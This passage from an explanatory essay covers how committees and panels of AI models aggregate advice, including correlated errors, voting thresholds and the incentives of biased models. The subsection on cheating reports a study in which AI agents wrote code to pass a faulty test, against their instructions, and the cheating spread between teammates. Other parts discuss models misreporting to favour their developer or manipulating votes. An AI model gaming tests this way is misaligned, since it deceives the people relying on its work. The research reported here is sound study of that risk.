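In the earlier models of large elections, each new voter adds a signal of the same quality, so even a small share of voters can identify the state if the electorate is large enough. But in *Divide and Confer*, each new sender leaves the others with less information. If 1 percent of the senders were honest, they would reveal only 1 percent of the variation in the state, whether there were a thousand senders or a million.

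Whether the sum of the senders' signals is divided by $\sqrt{N}$ matters even when no report can be checked against another. Suppose the state were the undivided sum, each signal had a variance of 1, and the senders' threshold for accepting were one unit lower than the receiver's. With 100 senders, the state has a standard deviation of 10, and the senders and receiver disagree about 4 percent of the time. With 10,000 senders, they disagree 0.4 percent of the time, so the receiver could let the senders decide and almost always get what she wanted. But if the state is the sum divided by $\sqrt{N}$, they disagree 34 percent of the time however many senders there are.

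The same is true of the health ministry. With six experts, exactly four tests are favourable 23 percent of the time, and in those cases the ministry wants to approve but the whole panel does not. If there were 600 experts and the two thresholds stayed the same distance apart, at 300.1 and 301.2, the ministry and the panel would disagree only 3 percent of the time. The ministry would still have to let the experts talk to each other before they reported, since separate reports would be as worthless as before.

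More advisers reduce the harm from bias if each adds evidence and the bias stays small compared with what is at stake. If 1,000 jurors pooled independent signals that were each correct with probability 0.7, they would almost always be nearly certain of the truth, so a juror who needed a 0.9 probability of guilt to convict would rarely disagree with a judge who needed 0.5. But officers who never want to fight would disagree with their commander however certain they were of the facts, so he needs to check their reports.

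Real groups probably fall between the two models. A thousand doctors who have each treated patients with the same drug add evidence about one fact, while a thousand shop managers who each know their own sales hold parts of a fixed amount of information about the company's total sales. But shops in the same town may have similar sales, so one manager's report could help check another's. Best and colleagues leave open whether such checks could give the receiver her ideal result when the total amount of information is fixed.

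### Commitment and mediation

With Wolinsky's groups or Battaglini's experts, the decision-maker does not have to promise anything, since she does what she thinks best after hearing them. But the health ministry must be able to stop its two groups from talking to each other. If they pooled their results, they would go back to recommending approval only when at least five tests were favourable.

The commander has to keep his promise even when he would rather break it. After hearing that the enemy is weak, he would prefer to attack than to reward an officer who wants to stay in camp. If the officers expect him to break the promise, those who never want to fight will always report a strong enemy. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that the promise is more credible when the rule is fixed before anyone receives information, as in a jury trial, or when a decision-maker faces many groups in turn and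 has a reputation to protect.

The chief executive can use a mediator instead. The managers report privately to the mediator, who applies the rule and tells her only whether to launch. She wants to follow either recommendation, because the expected state is 1/3 when the mediator recommends a launch and −4/15 when the mediator recommends against it. Best and colleagues proved that when the receiver chooses between two actions, she can always do as well with a mediator as she could by committing to a rule herself, though this may not hold with more than two actions.

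The mediator must keep the reports secret. A chief executive who saw that both managers had reported 1 would launch the product every time, and both managers would then have a reason to report 1 whatever they knew.

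## Panels of AI models as advisers

Many organisations now put the same question to several AI language models and follow the majority, for example to check facts, review code or grade other models' answers. If the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem hold for such a panel, adding models improves its decisions. One assumption, that each vote reports the voter's signal, is easier to meet here than in a jury. A model that receives only the question, and is not told about other voters or a voting rule, cannot consider when its vote is pivotal. The assumption that voters' errors are independent is much harder to meet.

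### Nine models, two votes

Kohli tested a panel of nine AI models, which carried only 2.18 effective votes, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models came from seven companies and were of the same generation as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each of the nine was right between 64 and 72 percent of the time.

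With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was actually right 72.0 percent of the time, while the best single model managed 71.8 percent. Three other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority | Best single model | Expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
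| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Agreement among the models was also much weaker evidence than it looked. All nine gave the same answer for 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those 319. Independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong only about 0.02 percent of the time.

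Some pairs may be hard for everyone, so Kohli sorted them into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, and simulated independent votes within each level. Difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between 94 and 72 percent. However, a sentence that is easy for people can still mislead every model, and this method would not count it as difficult. The models may therefore be like the jurors in the earlier example, who err independently once we know whether the evidence is misleading. Whether or not they are, adding similar models won't help.

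The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, because identifying that model requires the correct answers. On the first task, a user who picked one of the nine models at random would have been right 67.5 percent of the time, and following the majority would have added 4.5 percentage points.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Errors were only slightly more correlated on average between models from the same company than between models from different ones, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. People's errors are also correlated, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective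 votes on the first three tasks.

### Newer models and numerical estimates

More recent models also share their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models' most common answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

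Individually, the 15 models averaged 74.6 percent accuracy, so the vote was still much more accurate than a typical member. Unequal ability is probably one reason the vote did worse than the best model. The two weakest models were right only about 58 percent of the time, but their votes counted as much as Gemini's.

Manrique and colleagues report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and conclude that the models' answers collectively contain far more information than a vote can recover. But fifteen independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the shared errors arose because several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received.

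Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. The visitors who guessed the weight of Galton's ox made errors in both directions, which largely cancelled out. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked small open models for rough estimates of unknown quantities and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. About 87 percent of the squared error came from biases that all the copies shared, which averaging cannot remove. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference answer rose only from 31.6 percent for one copy to 33.4 percent for 30. Mixing models helped more, and a team of five different models did better than any of its members.

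### The limit for very large panels

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how accurate an unlimited number of correlated models could be. In their model, each question gives every AI model a score, and the AI model answers wrongly if its score falls below a cutoff. One part of the score is the same for all the AI models and the rest is specific to each. As the panel grows, the specific parts cancel out but the shared part remains. If each AI model is right with probability $\alpha$ and the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, then even the best way of combining the answers has an error rate that approaches

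$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the following error rates for an unlimited panel:

| Correlation of scores | Each model right 70% of the time | Each model right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |

The limit is above zero because the shared part of the score follows a normal distribution, so a few questions are always bad enough to mislead most of the panel. Other kinds of correlation do less harm. In the earlier example where members copied an opinion leader one time in ten, a large enough majority was still almost certain to be right.

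In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) estimated error correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models checked factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The scores of open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that level, a panel of unlimited size whose models are each right 80 percent of the time would still be wrong 14 percent of the time.

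Repeated answers from a single model were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00. Asking one model three times and following the majority therefore gained almost nothing.

### How many approvals to require

When a panel must approve or reject a proposal, correlated errors also affect how many approvals it should require. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a divided vote.

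Suppose five models review a computer program. Each approves a good program with probability 0.8, independently of the others. One bad program in ten contains a flaw that no model can detect, so all five approve it. Each model approves any other bad program with probability 0.1, again independently. Five approvals are then only 3.3 times as likely for a good program as for a bad one, while exactly four approvals are about 1,000 times as likely. The Sanhedrin's rule of acquitting a defendant whom every judge voted to convict follows the same logic, except that the unanimous vote may come from a captured court instead of a hidden flaw.

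Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of their test items and used them to choose the number of approvals required on the other half. They varied the relative weight given to wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Choosing a number to suit these weights, but assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by 13 percent compared with majority rule. Allowing for correlated errors changed the number required in 41 percent of cases, but reduced the loss by only another 3 percentage points. A designer who has no estimate of the correlations can therefore still get most of the benefit by considering which mistake is worse.

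### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models discussed so far answered separately, but AI agents that work in teams can also see what the others do, which adds a second source of correlation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid studied this with programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

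When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had passed. In the first round, 33 percent cheated, although the file was still empty and they had nobody to imitate. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 44 percent (30 of 68) cheated.

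This increase therefore came from a common cause and would have appeared even without contact between the agents. But Vaid also reports causal evidence that cheating spreads between agents. From the second round on, the file showed which of the teammates' code had been accepted, so other agents could imitate a successful cheat.

Agents that share their work can therefore pass on useful evidence, but also a way to get bad work accepted. The experiments involved writing code, so it is unclear how far the result applies to panels that answer factual questions. Still, an organiser can easily avoid the risk by collecting every answer before any model sees another's.

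This precaution has a drawback, because models can also improve when they see one another's answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five copies of the same model revise their answers to school mathematics problems over two further rounds, and accuracy rose from 34 to 62 percent. But the gain was nearly the same with one teammate as with 29. Much of the improvement probably came from the chance to reason, because the models had to give their first answer before any explanation. A single model could have had that chance without a team.

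### Shared errors and deliberate misreports

The correlated votes that Kohli measured can arise when models honestly misread a sentence or when biased models misreport in order to change the decision, so correlation alone does not distinguish the two. A better test is to change the consequences of an answer while keeping the evidence the same, because an honest mistake should not depend on who benefits from it.

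Vaid's experiment comes close to such a test. The problems stayed the same, but a sentence about what would be accepted raised the cheating rate from 7 to 44 percent. This suggests the agents were responding to a reward, though some may have taken the sentence as permission.

Misreporting would be especially hard to detect in a panel of copies. Copies of a model have the same training, so if training gave one of them a preference about some subject, the others have it too. Suppose a model gives good medical advice, except that it recommends its developer's drug whenever that drug is an option, regardless of the evidence. Nine copies would all recommend the drug. The army commander in the earlier example could check each officer against the majority because he expected the others to be honest. Here, the same check would reward the biased answer. A good record on other medical questions would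 not reveal the problem either.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing whether models can misreport their preferences to their own advantage. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. The model is given a ranking of the options to treat as its own preferences and sees the other four ballots. In half the elections, it could get a better result by submitting a dishonest ballot.

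For example, suppose the model ranks C first, A second and B last. The other ballots split evenly between A and B, and a tie goes to B. An honest vote for C elects B, while a vote for A elects A. A program checks every possible ballot, so the benchmark can distinguish a successful manipulation from a failed attempt. Some prompts ask the model to get the best result it can, and others ask for an honest vote or remind it that honesty matters.

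Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have so far reported only baselines, with no results for language models. In one baseline, a voter who submits random valid ballots finds a profitable manipulation 22 percent of the time when one exists. Even if a model did much better, that would show only that it can manipulate an election when given a goal, not whether models have goals of their own that conflict with a user's.

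It also leaves the central prediction about juries untested, because the model sees the other ballots and has no private evidence about a state of the world. To test the prediction directly, researchers could give several models separate evidence, tell them the voting rule, and check whether they vote against their own evidence more often under a unanimity rule, as the students in the jury experiment did.

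McLennan's argument applies to AI models that share a goal, since it depends only on their payoffs. But a developer who controls the whole panel does not need the models' behavior to be an equilibrium. If the group does best when one member ignores its evidence, the developer could program one model to do so, or collect all the evidence and apply Bayes' rule.

### Competition between biased models

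A user may benefit from models with different biases. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), several companies each offer a model. Each company cares about what the user decides, but none has the same goals as the user. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' goals comes close to the user's, which means that the user's goals lie near the *convex hull* of the companies' goals (the set of all such averages).

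Suppose a doctor is choosing between drugs A and B, and each drug's maker offers an AI model. Each company values the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The bonus averages 0.1 across the two companies whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average of their goals favors the same drug as the doctor's goal, although both companies are biased.

Suppose a patient would get a benefit of 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, but both models lead the doctor to prescribe A. The maker of B gets 0.5. If it offered an honest model instead, the doctor would prescribe B, and it would get 0.6 plus its bonus of 0.2. It would gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

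The general proof works the same way. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the user's goals and the closest weighted average of the companies' goals, after adding a constant if necessary. If switching to a perfectly aligned model would benefit the user by more than $2\varepsilon$, the weighted average of the companies' payoffs would also rise, so at least one company would gain by offering such a model. In equilibrium, the user therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with having a perfectly aligned model.

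The proof requires that an aligned model would lead to the same decision whichever company offered it. Collina and colleagues give three sets of conditions:

- The user consults all the models and makes the best use of their answers, and an aligned model could lead her to the best action given everything she and the models know.
- The user follows a simpler routine. She honestly tells each model what she expects from each action, and usually but not always chooses the one that looks best. An aligned model then only needs to give her good estimates, but the guarantee allows for further losses from imprecise estimates and poor choices.
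- The user tries out all the models and then relies only on the one that serves her best. This result needs no further assumptions about the information.

The user does not need to know the weights in the average. But the guarantee depends on the companies being biased in different directions. If both models came from the maker of A, every weighted average would favour A by 0.2. The value of $\varepsilon$ would be 0.1, and the doctor could lose up to 0.2, which is no better than the guarantee for one of these models alone. Adding more models with the same bias would not improve the guarantee.

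Models with different biases may still share errors, which competition does not remove. The theorem compares the user's result with what she would get from an aligned model with the same information as the competing models. If that information wrongly indicates that a drug is safe, the aligned model is wrong too. Kohli's results are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they limit what it can guarantee.

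To see whether the main assumption is realistic, Collina and colleagues reworded a prompt 100 times to create 100 AI raters with slightly different values. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the weighted average of the raters that best fit the target ratings had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single rater. On films, where the target was the average human rating, it had more than 70 percent less. A simple average did worse than the best single rater on films, so the weights matter. In a survey of Americans' opinions, weighted averages of nine language models' answers also matched individual people better than any one model did.

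They also simulated small markets in which up to six companies compete to be the user's choice. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. The user often did much better with two companies than with one.

Neither test shows that real companies would behave this way. The theorems assume that the companies have reached an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute, and that the user knows how each model behaves. They also assume that each company commits to a fixed model before anyone uses it. Collina and colleagues consider this commitment realistic for current models, but note that cheap-talk theory may fit better if agents start adapting their behaviour.

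### Better weights and abstention

A user can give more weight to the more accurate models instead of giving every model one vote. If there are two options and the models' errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A model that is right 90 percent of the time then gets 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60 percent of the time. This is why it took all six colleagues in the earlier example to overrule the expert.

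The models' accuracies are often unknown, because nobody has the correct answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimate them from records of how well the models' answers predict one another. Suppose the first and second of three models agree 74 percent of the time, the first and third 58 percent, and the second and third 56 percent. If each question has two options, errors are independent, and each model is right more than half the time, their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 60 percent, respectively.

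The "surprisingly popular" method also uses predictions, and is designed for crowds in which most people share a mistaken belief. Ai and colleagues proved that in their setting it gives the correct option a smaller expected lead than majority voting does, so they reversed it. Their version compares the votes for each option with the number expected if every model had answered differently. In a simulation with two options and four independent models of accuracy 0.6 to 0.9, majority voting was right 85 percent of the time, the original method 80 percent and the reversed method 90 percent.

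The gains were smaller with real models. With four models, including GPT-4o, the weighted vote beat the majority by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three sets of questions. Shared errors can look like accuracy. Suppose two copies of a model are right 60 percent of the time and always agree, while a third model is independent and right 80 percent of the time. The calculation that worked for the three independent models would estimate that the copies are always right and that the best model is right only 56 percent of the time. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to errors that are not independent, and their weighted votes still beat the majority with eight models, some of them from the same family. But Kohli tried other weighting methods, including one that used the correct answers to set the weights, and the reliable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy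 and the accuracy predicted for independent errors.

Another option is to let unreliable models abstain, as less-informed voters do in McMurray's elections. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), agents first answer practice questions and learn whether they were right. Each then votes only if it is confident enough that its accuracy is above one half. An agent that starts with no idea of its accuracy and gets three answers right and two wrong is 66 percent confident of this. It votes if the required confidence is 50 percent and abstains if the requirement is 75 percent.

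Karge extended Condorcet's theorem to such groups and tested the results in simulations, but only discussed how they might apply to language models. The theorem assumes that the agents err independently. Whether an agent votes also depends on its overall record, not on how sure it is about the question at hand. Every model in Kohli's panel was right at least 64 percent of the time on the first task, so all nine would vote after enough practice. They would still be unanimously wrong about the same 29 pairs of sentences.
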